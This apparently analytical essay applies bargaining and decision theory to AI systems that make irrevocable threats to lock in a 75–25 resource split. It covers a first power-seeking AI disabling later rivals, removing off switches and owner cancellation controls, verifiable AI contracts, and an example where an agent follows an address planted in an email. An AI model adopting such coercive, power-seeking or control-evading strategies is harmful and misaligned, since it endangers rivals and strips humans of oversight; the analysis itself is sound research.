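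A hasty commitment could rule out simulated conflict in the same way. If A wires its mechanism to start a real fight and destroys the switch, the two sides can't substitute a coin toss later, even if both want one. A could build in an exception for a simulated fight, but it would have to think of this before committing, and any delay gives C a chance to commit first.

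## Later entrants and shifts in power

C needs A's consent to renegotiate the 75–25 division, but not to overturn it by force. At first C has no reason to try, because it has 25 units and a fight is worth only 20 to it. But that figure assumes an even chance of winning, which might not last for decades. A new actor that took no part in the original bargain might also appear.

### Which divisions hold under the threat of war

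Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight, given that war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and c be the damage war does to A and C, as fractions of the whole prize. Fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − c to C. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + c, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range. Its width is a + c, so a more destructive war makes more divisions stable.

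In the 100-unit example, each side loses 30 units by going to war, so C's share is stable if the number of units C holds is within 30 of its percentage chance of winning.

| C's chance of winning | Value of a fight to C | Value of a fight to A | Stable shares for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 to 80 |
| 55% | 25 | 15 | 25 to 85 |
| 70% | 40 | 0 | 40 to 100 |
| 80% | 50 | −10 | 50 to 100 |

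C's thresholds for refusing a demand, 55% if left with 25 units and 70% if left with 40, therefore also apply when power shifts after a division. C would prefer to fight only above 80% if it held half the units, but at just over 51% if A had taken 79. Growth takes longer to erode a larger early share, but such a share is easier to overturn by force.

Fearon's result requires that the parties can divide the prize finely, don't enjoy gambling, and roughly agree about the odds of winning. If A and C each put their own chance of winning above 80%, each expects more than 50 units from fighting, so no division satisfies both.

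The thresholds are much lower for a resource that yields 100 units every year, because a single loss of 30 units matters less. If C values each year at 95% of the one before, any chance of winning above about 27% would lead it to fight rather than accept 25 units a year forever.

### When A cannot back down

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), a side is "dissatisfied" if it prefers fighting to the current division. If both sides know the odds of winning a war and those odds won't change again, a flexible holder would always rather concede enough to satisfy a dissatisfied rival than fight, however large the concession. The holder can concede just enough to make the rival indifferent between accepting and fighting, and keep everything the war would have destroyed.

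Suppose C's chance of winning rises to 65%, so a fight is worth 35 units to C and 5 to A. If A were flexible, it would hand over 10 units and keep 65. If A has destroyed the off switch, it can't make this concession, so C fights. A's expected holding then falls from 75 units to 5, while C's rises only from 25 to 35.

The winner of the war takes everything, less the damage, and A still has a 35% chance of winning, so the war doesn't produce the 65–35 division the two sides could have agreed on. An irrevocable commitment can therefore keep a division fixed while power shifts a little, and then cause a war when power shifts a little more.

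A could design its mechanism to reduce the demand as C grows stronger. This would avoid the war, but it would also reward C for arming and exaggerating its strength. Fearon argues that such incentives to mislead are one of two main reasons rational states fail to reach a peaceful deal. A would need a measure of C's power that C couldn't fake.

The odds can also change during a long struggle. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) models two sides that use up resources as they fight, while conditions drift unpredictably in favour of one or the other. In the only equilibrium, each side quits once conditions become bad enough for it, and until then both fight on. If one side is less willing to quit, the other quits sooner. A's commitment might therefore lead C to quit early, but if conditions turn against A, it can't quit to limit its losses.

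Gieczewski also finds that handing over part of the prize during the struggle doesn't help if both sides value every part equally. The concession is unconditional, so the rival can keep it and go on fighting for the rest. A concession can help when the parts differ, as with territory, if it weakens the rival's motive to fight more than the holder's. In the earlier example, the 10 units keep the peace only if C accepts them as a settlement.

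### Newcomers who were not part of the bargain

Suppose a newcomer, N, appears after A and C have divided everything. N has no units to risk, and it could fight A for A's 75 units. If each side again loses the equivalent of 30 units by fighting, N gains from attacking when its chance of winning is above 40%. C would need a chance above 55%, because it would be risking the 25 units it already has.

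With even odds of winning, N can expect to gain 7.5 units by fighting A. A could avoid the fight by giving N about 8 units, but if it must keep all 75, it would have to fight. A's larger share makes it a more attractive target than C, since even a certain victory over C would gain N only 25 units and use up 30.

A's commitment can still deter N. If the mechanism starts a fight with anyone who takes any of the 75 units, N faces the same kind of choice as C did. N does better to leave A alone if it learns of the mechanism before making its own commitment and has less than a 40% chance of winning. This works even if A didn't predict that N would exist.

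N's decision theory may not matter much either. If N is strong enough to expect a gain from fighting, it will fight regardless of its decision theory. If N is weak, it might yield even if it is updateless, provided A made its demand without knowing anything about N. N would have more reason to refuse if A would have dropped the demand when facing newcomers that resist.

A would find N harder to deal with if N had a commitment of its own. N's developer might build N to insist on 50 units before either the developer or N has learned of A's mechanism. Although N arrives later than A, A's demand could not have influenced N's commitment. Even if C gave up all 25 of its units, N would still be 25 short, so A and N would fight.

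A smaller demand could fall entirely on C. Suppose N has committed to getting 20 units from someone. C is still flexible and expects 12.5 − 30 = −17.5 from fighting over its 25 units at even odds, so it hands over 20 and keeps 5, while A keeps 75. A newcomer can therefore make the causal agent even poorer without reducing the early committer's share.

C could also gain from N's arrival. C and N might reach a deal that excludes A, if they can protect what they hold. N might instead sell C weapons. If these raise C's chance of winning a war against A from 50% to 56%, C has a reason to fight even if N stays out.

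### When an early share buys the power to defend it

So far a larger share has not made A stronger, though it probably would if the resource were computing power or territory. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resource. With 75 units, A then has a 75% chance of winning, and a fight is worth −5 to C. C can no longer gain by attacking, and A could even demand the remaining 25 units.

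C would have thought of this before accepting the first demand. If C expects to end up with less than 20, it should fight at the start, while the odds are still even. A therefore has to convince C that it will stop at 75, and a mechanism that only enforces the first demand doesn't do that. Fearon gives the example of Finland. In 1939 it refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

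*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models a state that can demand a little territory in each period. If small transfers change the odds of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight. The demanding state takes slices just small enough that the other would rather give way. This model fits a gradual advance better than a single early demand for 75.

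The long-run result depends on how strongly the odds respond to shares. Suppose again that the resource yields 100 units a year, that both sides value each year at 95% of the one before, and that a war would cause C a one-time loss of 30 units. A makes all the proposals and starts with 75 of the 100 units.

If each unit above 50 adds half a percentage point to A's chance of winning, A wins a war 62.5% of the time. C is dissatisfied, and A keeps the peace by conceding about 1 unit in the first year and slightly less in each later year. A's holdings fall to 64 units after 14 years and eventually approach 53. Fearon calls such conditions "defense dominance". Almost any starting point leads to the same rough balance, so an early lead has no permanent effect.

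If each unit adds one and a half percentage points instead, A starts with an 87.5% chance of winning. Under this "offense dominance", each gain makes the next one easier, and A takes everything within about 17 years. If each unit adds exactly one point, A also gains units, but would take more than three centuries to go from 50 to 75. Fearon finds similar patterns under many other bargaining rules, as long as shares move steadily in one direction.

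The reply that early gains protect themselves is thus strongest when attack is easy. When defence is easy, A can keep the peace only by accepting less, which a fixed demand for 75 would prevent. In the defence-dominant example, fighting is worth about 36 units a year to C, well above the 25 that the mechanism would leave it.

### Striking before the balance shifts

If A foresees that C will become stronger, it might attack C before that happens. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack. The rising side would like to promise moderation, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise.

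Suppose A and C are evenly matched this year, C will be stronger from next year on, and the yearly yields and costs are as before. Fearon's condition implies that A should attack now if C's chance of winning will rise above about 53%. This is true even if C offers A all of the first year's output, because A's loss of bargaining power would be permanent and the war costs only 30 units.

A war that did permanent damage would make A more cautious. In Powell's version, war destroys a fixed fraction of every future year's output. If the sides are very patient and war destroys a tenth, A attacks when it expects C's chance to rise by more than about 11 percentage points. If war destroys a fifth, the threshold is 25 points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough to make A attack. Powell shows that the same condition explains wars over a mountain pass or other position that would suddenly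 make its holder stronger.

A's mechanism could make a preventive attack unnecessary. Fearon notes that if the declining side could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power wouldn't fall. But the commitment works only while C still prefers its share to a fight. In the original 100-unit example, if C's chance of winning will rise to 65%, A can expect a later war that is worth only 5 to it, compared with 20 for fighting now. A committer that expects to decline that far therefore has a reason to strike early or to let its commitment expire.

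C could try to remove the motive by transferring some of the sources of its new strength to A, or by limiting its growth. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them. Compensation requires C to have something it can transfer reliably.

Powell adds a reason for war that doesn't depend on either side growing stronger. Deterring an attack forever may cost more than trying to eliminate the rival. If A must spend 10 units a year on deterrence and counts each year's spending at 95% of the previous year's, the total comes to 200 units in present value. A might prefer war if it expected to lose less than that by fighting.

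The historical evidence for purely preventive wars is weaker than the theory might suggest. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, which made them more willing to risk war. But Fearon points out that they seem to have hoped Russia would back down, so he treats their fear as one cause among several.

### How long a lead in AI lasts

Recent AI models give some idea of how soon a rival can catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares proprietary models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. For each major open-weight release, he counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index.

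Several leading releases between 2024 and 2026 were roughly two to six months behind. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. Across these releases, the gap didn't narrow steadily.

The gap also grows between releases. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that "resets every release cycle" and puts the average at about four months.

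The lag may be longer for hacking, which matters more in a conflict. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index matches the score the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for two recent open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

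The leading closed developers are more evenly matched. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of one another on Epoch AI's general index. Google's latest model scored 166, nine points more than the one it released in early September.

These measurements suggest that an actor relying only on better models would have months, not decades, before others reached its present level. They might still not overtake it, because the leader may have improved its own models by then. Raschka notes that laboratories may have had equally good private models earlier. A follower with the same model may also have far fewer chips to run it on.

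A short lag could matter much more if progress accelerated. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete with 50% reliability. For closed models, that length currently doubles every 5.5 months, so the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If it doubled every month, the same lag would let the leader handle tasks 21 times as long. An early committer might then have a large enough advantage to act before anyone caught up.

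### When the first system can shut out later ones

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this possibility in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligent AI system or several will shape the future. They assume that the first powerful, power-seeking system will try to disable later ones as soon as it can. It succeeds if its attack is ready before a rival has prepared a defence:

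attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how much later the rival starts to develop. If both systems take the same time to become powerful, that time does not affect the condition. The rival has to make up its lag as well as prepare its defence, so the first system can win even if defending is faster than attacking.

In one example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, lags probably last months, while attacks and defences take days. Their illustrative probabilities give at least a 92% chance that only one system survives. In another example, the average lag is 15 units of time, attacks take 30 and defences take 3, so the first system has only about a 0.3% chance of shutting out the second.

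Under the model, two established powers, A and C, could also coexist and still keep out a newcomer, N. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If C starts 5 days after A, it is safe by day 15, before A can attack. If N starts 60 days after A, it is not safe until day 70, and A can disable it long before then. With the 64-day lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the same defence time, the leader would have 74 days to prepare its attack.

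That last figure is only an illustration, because the lag between public models may differ greatly from the lag between autonomous systems able to disable each other. The companies behind today's AI systems also don't attack every competitor as soon as they can. The model leaves out anyone who might protect the newcomer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity when both sides invest little, because a defender is unlikely to find the same flaw as the attacker. A defender with enough resources can find and fix most flaws, so a newcomer backed by a rich state would be harder to shut out.

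C, a third power, might provide that protection itself by drawing A's forces away, which could make a fairer division possible. But N might also make demands of C. If C expects that, it may prefer to keep its 25 units and let A disable N.

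## Whether commitments can be made, checked and carried out

The calculations so far depend on the assumptions in premise 3 that A's mechanism works and that C knows it works. A real mechanism would satisfy this premise only if A could bind itself, C could see that A had done so, and the penalty would follow if C refused.

### Ways to bind an AI system

An AI system could bind itself by rewriting its own code so that it will fight if C refuses. But a system that can rewrite its code once can probably do so again. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists as weaknesses of commitment by source code that the code may change after inspection and that it may be impossible to inspect fully. A might also show C a copy that is sure to fight, while an unaltered copy holds the real controls. To rule this out, C would have to establish that no other system can call off the fight, which is much harder than reading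 one program.

A could instead build a successor with fixed instructions and hand it the weapons. This stops A from backing out only if A can't replace the successor. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to detect secret replacements. An inspector reruns the declared model on recorded inputs, with the same random seed, and compares its answers with the ones the system gave. If a substitute has a 90% chance of passing each check, it has a 12% chance of passing 20 independent ones. This method suits a system that makes many small decisions, but it would not expose a substitute that differs from the declared successor only in refusing to start the war.

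Hardware could rule out some later edits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips whose owner can commit them to a set of rules for a fixed period. Even the owner could not cancel the rules, and the chips could prove to others that the rules were in force. Rivals could promise to renew the rules well before they expire, so that a missed renewal would serve as a warning. But the rules would bind only those chips, and A might own others.

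Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that carry out their terms automatically. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that giving one player such a contract is equivalent to letting that player commit first. In an example from *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), a vendor who commits first can charge the full amount that an item is worth to the buyer.

These contracts still depend on people and machines outside them. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) points out that whoever puts the transactions in order can see other parties' commitments and insert a profitable move just before or after them. An attacker could also disrupt the network so that a rival's commitment never arrives. If the contract receives false information about the world, it will carry out the wrong terms.

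Owners could also block or cancel a commitment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations require explicit approval before an AI agent commits to anything irreversible or very valuable, and that contracts include cancellation periods. These are sensible precautions, but A would have to give them up because they would let someone call off the fight.

### A proof for every action

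*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a stricter way to bind an AI agent. The parties write their agreement as conditions that a computer can check. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through approved tools. Before each action, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep to the conditions, even allowing for facts the agent can't see. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

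In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address planted in an email. It can't prove that either action is allowed, so neither happens. Once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, the Airlock releases the agency's €300 payment, which it has held from the start.

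Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold even if the agent is malicious. The parties don't have to trust the agent, but they do have to trust the proof checker, the seal around the agent, and the description of what each tool can do. The Airlock also needs control over whatever the contract protects. This is easy to arrange for €300, but to enforce A's demand for 75 units, it would need control of A's weapons and a reliable way to tell whether C had refused. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that contracts that could strengthen threats might need additional approval.

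### What the target can see

Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that computer systems might be much better than people at showing others how they work. In a well-known example, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two such programs cooperate, but each would defect against a cooperative program written slightly differently. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls such early designs brittle.

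Di Giovanni and Clifton thought the systems of 2023 were not capable of full mutual transparency. Sun and colleagues reported in the same year that it was possible to prove cryptographically what a neural network about the size of GPT-2 had computed, but that doing so made the network 10 to 20 times slower to run. Later systems may do better, but even with proof that A ran a certain model, C would still not know what that model will do if C refuses.

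A may also have reasons to hide how its mechanism works. In one of Di Giovanni and Clifton's examples, a country can prove how strong its army is only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. Similarly, if A revealed enough about its mechanism to convince C, C might learn how to disable it.

C accepts a demand for 75 if it thinks there is more than an 83% chance that A is bound, so it doesn't need to be certain. Suppose C initially thinks the chance is 50%, and its inspection gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the inspection finds a working mechanism, C's estimate rises to 90%, and it accepts. If C had started at 10%, the same result would raise its estimate only to 50%. In that case, the inspection would have to be right about 98% of the time for C to accept.

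### Bagwell's result and the reply to it

Inspection causes a subtler problem when C already expects A to bind itself. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first move can eliminate the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example. Its payoffs are shown below, with the leader's payoff first and the moves renamed to fit the case of A and C.

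| | Follower yields | Follower holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Leader binds himself | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader stays flexible | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, she yields when he has bound himself, because yielding gets her 2 and holding out gets her 1. When he has stayed flexible, she holds out, which gets her 4 instead of 3. The leader therefore binds himself and gets 5 instead of 4.

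Now suppose she receives a signal that is right 99% of the time. If she is certain that he will bind himself, she will treat any signal to the contrary as an error and yield anyway. But then he can stay flexible and get 6, so she had no good reason to be certain. If neither player randomises, then in the only equilibrium he stays flexible and she holds out, as they would if she had no signal.

The 100-unit example has the same weakness if the mechanism costs anything to build. If C is so sure A has built the mechanism that it would give in whatever the inspection found, A can save money by bluffing.

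Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised choices. In the example, there is another equilibrium in which the leader binds himself 99% of the time. The follower always yields if the signal shows that the leader is bound, and yields about half the time if it doesn't. The leader can then expect 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy shows that an equilibrium of this kind exists if the signal is right at least 75% of the time, and even at 75% the leader can expect 4.5. There is also an equilibrium in which the leader rarely binds himself, but van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose among equilibria favours the one with frequent commitment.

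An experiment supports them. In Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), students in Berlin played a similar game for money, with a new partner each round. When the signal was right 99% of the time, the number of first movers who chose the committing move rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. When it was right 90% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a longer session at 90%, 9 of the 11 first movers were choosing it by the end. Second movers mostly trusted the signal, failing to yield only 16 of the 212 times it indicated the committing move.

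With more than two players, noise can remove some of the outcomes that commitment would produce. But *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that at least one of these outcomes approximately survives, apart from special coincidences in the payoffs. C therefore can't count on a little noise to protect it.

C might be better protected if it had to give up something small to observe A's move. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower must give up even a little of her payoff to observe the leader's move, the payoffs are the same as if she couldn't observe it at all. If she is sure what she would see, she won't give up anything to look, and a leader who knows this has no reason to bind himself. The leader's advantage returns if the players are less than perfectly rational. A could also try to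 restore it by sending evidence that C can check with almost no effort. Machine-checkable proofs suit this well, since they can be hard to find but easy to verify.

### Promises that outsiders can check afterwards

Outsiders can enforce some promises without looking inside the parties, as long as they can check afterwards what the parties did. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe two countries in a dispute over part of a seaway. Each can assert its claim by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, it wins the disputed part and gets a payoff of 5, while the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each. If both send navies, they fight and get −10 each.

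The countries could agree to settle the matter with a token game, in which each writes down "navy" or "announcement" instead of acting. If only one writes "navy", they hold a public lottery for the entire seaway, which is worth more undivided. The country that wrote "navy" wins with probability two thirds. Winning is worth 8 and losing is worth −1, so that country can expect 5 on average, as before, and the other can expect 2 instead of 0. If both write "navy", a different lottery gives them some chance of avoiding war.

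Outsiders can see the papers, the lottery and the ships, so a court or concern for reputation can hold the countries to the agreement. If a country instead promised to give its negotiator different goals, others would need to see how the negotiator made decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this may be impossible when the decisions happen in people's minds. They also suggest that outside enforcement nearly always requires promises that somebody can check afterwards.

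A's threat meets this standard only if C refuses, because everybody then sees whether A fights. If C accepts, nobody learns whether the mechanism was real, and a successful bluff goes unpunished.

### When the time comes to fight

If C refuses while A can still choose, A will carry out the threat only if it would lose more by backing down than the 30 units it would gain from an equal split instead of a fight. It could lose a large deposit. It could also lose reputation, if fighting C would make later rivals accept 25 units instead of 50. A would gain 25 units from each of those rivals, so reputation alone would be enough only if A expected at least two of them. If A would not lose enough by backing down, the threat has to be carried out automatically.

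Automation seems to make threats somewhat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft there. Some read that President Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. In the first study, with 800 members of the public, those who read about the automatic system put the chance of a nuclear strike 12 percentage points higher. Of this group, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11% of those who read that Putin would decide.

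Two other studies, one with about 1,060 members of the public and one with 117 members of Parliament, left out the statement about who would make the final decision. The evidence that automation helps was inconsistent across the three studies. Many people were also willing to defy a threat they had reason to take seriously. In the first study, 45% still supported using missiles and aircraft after an explicit nuclear threat. The scenario also favoured the threatener by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was on.

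Automation also makes mistakes harder to stop. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it an error and did not report it to his superiors. If A's mechanism has no off switch, nobody can do what Petrov did. Suppose the mechanism has a 1% chance each year of starting a fight by mistake with any given rival. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one accidental fight is 26% with one rival and 78% with five.

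### Guarding a share for decades

So far C has made only one choice, to accept or refuse, and A can see it. If the division is supposed to last, C can also accept it and then cheat. Suppose C keeps 25 units openly and secretly takes another 10 from A's share. If A's mechanism detects this, it starts a fight worth 20 to C. Cheating therefore gains C 10 units if it goes undetected and loses it only 5 if it is detected, so C does better on average by cheating unless the chance of detection is at least two thirds. As in Fearon's model, a less one-sided division is easier to enforce. If A had demanded 60 and left C with 40, a fight would lose C 20 units, and any chance of detection above one third would deter the same theft.

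A might not want to enforce its demand against small thefts anyway. If C takes 10 units, A still has 65, far more than the 20 it could expect from a fight. A could make its mechanism respond automatically to every missing unit, but a more sensitive mechanism is more likely to start a fight by mistake.

C could also make itself harder to hurt. It accepted 25 units because its losses in a fight would be 30. If it spreads its data centres and factories widely enough to bring those losses below 25, it will do better by fighting. A threat to retaliate could help too, if A still has a choice. If C can add 20 units to A's losses, a fight is worth nothing to A, and A would have to lose more than 50 units by backing down for its own threat to be worth carrying out. Retaliation won't stop a mechanism that is already running, though C might be able to hack it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games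 in which many players who could exploit a weakness in an enemy's nuclear command system did so.

Watching rivals uses some of A's resources even if nobody cheats. Suppose watching one rival takes a quarter of a unit a year, and A counts each year's spending at 95% of the previous year's. Watching one rival forever then takes 5 units in present value, and watching five takes 25, which is everything A gained by demanding 75 units instead of an equal split. If A counts each year at 99% of the one before, watching a single rival uses up the gain. A can sustain this more easily if the resource yields 100 units every year, because A then gets its extra 25 units every year.

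### Narrow terms and sweeping claims

Commitments are most likely to pass all three tests when they concern something specific that already exists, such as money held in the Airlock or a five-year limit on certain chips. The parties can state the terms exactly and check them with little effort. The penalty is also easy to carry out, because it takes away something the enforcer already controls.

A demand for 75% of everything C will ever produce does badly on every test. A would have to define resources that nobody has discovered or invented yet. Ciliberto and colleagues show how easily even a simple contract can go wrong, using the example of a trip whose flight and hotel both meet the terms but are for different dates. C would have to believe that the mechanism will still work in several decades, and A would have to monitor C's whole economy for as long as the claim lasted.

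A commitment with narrow terms can still involve very large stakes. A might threaten to destroy one energy source or trade route for which C has no substitute. If the mechanism for carrying out the threat were built into the resource itself, C could inspect it, and A would have to monitor only that resource. Practical difficulties of enforcement weaken this version of the argument least, although C can escape the threat by finding a substitute.

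A could also try to build a lasting claim by renewing short, narrow commitments. Each expiry would give C a chance to bind itself first, and any freedom the terms left to A would limit what A could gain. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, study leaders who can commit only to keeping their action within one of several separate ranges. Such a leader does at least as well as one who can't commit at all, but never better than one who can commit to an exact action.

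## Whether the targets would become resistant, and how soon

If A has to renew its commitment every few years, C has time to change between renewals. Premise 5 is that C does not acquire a resistant disposition (a settled policy of refusing some demands) in time. Yet a causal agent has a good reason to want one, because it would much rather A had never built the mechanism.

### What a causal agent would change about itself

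Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal agent that will be copied exactly and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent can rewrite itself. If it stays as it is, both will defect. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. A causal agent would therefore choose to give up causal decision theory. But if it misses this chance and gets another after the copying, it declines, because rewriting itself would no longer change the copy, and cooperating would lose it a point whatever the copy does.

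C can protect itself from A in the same way if A has not examined it yet. Suppose A will read C's code next month. As before, C gains 25 units from being an agent that refuses if it faces a compliance-dependent threat, and loses 5 if it faces an unconditional demand. C therefore gains on average from rewriting itself to refuse if it thinks the chance of an unconditional demand is below five sixths.

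C would then have turned itself into a Son of CDT. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, a causal agent that rewrites itself will act from then on in whatever way it would have been best to commit to at the time of the rewrite. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a short entry on an explanatory website, applies this to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examines the successor itself, the successor takes one box, because its design influenced the prediction. It takes both boxes if the predictor examined only the parent and inferred the successor's choice from it. Any agents that the successor builds will keep the time of the original rewrite as their cut-off.

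### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail shows how vulnerable this cut-off leaves an agent. The virus and the $100 million demand are the same as in Counterfactual Blackmail, but the researcher already has the agent's original source code. The agent knows this and has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and has to predict what the agent will do with it.

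The agent would apparently do best to rule out payment. The researcher could then predict this from the original code, and would not release the virus.

A causal agent, however, declines to rewrite itself so that it refuses to pay. The researcher predicts its behavior by studying a copy of its original code, and nothing the agent does now can affect that copy. If the copy would rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher will leave the agent alone whatever the agent does. If the copy would not, the researcher will release the virus, and an agent that has ruled out payment will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The change therefore cannot help the agent and might harm it. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of the attack would even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

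The agent would decline for the same reason long before anyone stole its code. Its original code existed before it made any choices, so it never believes it can influence a prediction based on that code.

A causal agent that chooses a whole policy in advance, judging each policy by its effects, refuses to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail, but Soares and Fallenstein find that it still pays in Retro Blackmail. To refuse in that case, an agent has to treat its own reasoning and the copy's as the same calculation, and so expect the copy to reach the same conclusion.

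### An example with dates

Suppose C has to divide 100 units with A and, separately, another 100 units with B. A reads C's code on day 1. C rewrites itself on day 10, and B reads the new code on day 20. On day 30, A and B each decide whether to build a mechanism and demand 75. Each will do so only if it predicts that C will yield.

On day 10, C can still influence what B will read. It adopts a policy of refusing B, and B foresees this and settles for an equal split. But C can't influence what A has already read. C would gain nothing by refusing A and would lose 5 units if A went ahead, so it keeps its old policy towards A. It ends up with 50 units from B and 25 from A. Without the change it would have had 25 from each, and with a policy of refusing both from the beginning it would have had 50 from each.

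The version of the code a rival reads matters more than when the rival reads it. If B had studied an archived copy from day 1 instead of the new code, C would have yielded to B as well. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies, so rivals can keep studying an early version for as long as they like.

Retro Blackmail leaves out one option for C, which is to send A proof of a new policy before day 30. If C can do this, the policy does affect what A decides, so C has an ordinary causal reason to refuse A too. A might try to avoid seeing the proof, like Schelling's bargainer who can't be reached by mail. Avoiding it works only if C expects it to, because if C has already bound itself to refuse, A's ignorance leads to a fight.

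### What successor it would really choose

Researchers disagree about how serious the remaining weakness is. A pessimistic comment on the essay *can you control the past* argues that a causal agent cannot really fix itself, because its successor will still neglect correlations from before the change. A rival could exploit this by adopting a policy of demanding nearly everything from any successor a causal agent builds. The causal agent would treat that policy as fixed and build a successor that gives in, as the rival predicted.

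A more optimistic reply is that the rival would need to know where each successor came from. Many AI systems may have a causal reasoner in their ancestry, especially if their ancestry includes the people who built them. So the rival needs a rule for deciding which descendants to exploit, and C can look for a design that falls outside the rule. C might also hide its successor's origins. If the rival can't tell the successors of causal agents from other systems, it has to treat them all alike, and demanding 75 benefits it only if more than about 55% of the whole group would yield.

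Causal decision theory also doesn't prescribe any particular successor. C will build whatever it expects to do best against the rivals it expects to meet. If those rivals rewarded agents for always choosing the alphabetically first option, C would build an agent that always chose it. Son of CDT is the likely choice only if rivals respond to what the successor will do and not to how it makes decisions.

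This flexibility may help C against strangers, but it doesn't help against A in the example with dates, because A knows exactly which system it has studied.

### Resistance from the start

Developers can avoid the problem of old code by making the first version resistant, as a causal agent itself would do in their place.

The targets could use functional decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares an agent and an accurate predictor of that agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a functional agent assumes that if it refuses, a good predictor will probably have expected it to.

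In the earlier case, A makes its demand only if it predicts that C will yield, and its predictions are right 90% of the time. A functional agent, like an evidential one, values refusing at 47 units and accepting at 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 50 = 27.5. But unlike an evidential agent, it still refuses after it has seen the mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such agents don't need binding commitments, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot.

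Schwarz, who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, rejects this advice in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a blackmailer who can ruin you by revealing a secret but wants only a single payment of $1. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory, you should not pay, because blackmailers usually don't target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since the blackmailer has already targeted you and you can't choose to have avoided him. But he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

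The disagreement is partly about how to measure success. Agents who give in do better once they have received a demand, but agents with a reputation for refusing may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer demands. Schwarz agrees that a designer should take this into account, but he points out that the best design then depends on the environment, which might include someone who sets out to punish agents that follow functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider this an unfair test because it punishes agents for how they decide. They regard a test as fair if it responds only to predictions of what agents will do. A's threat is fair in this sense, but C's designer has to prepare for unfair rivals as well.

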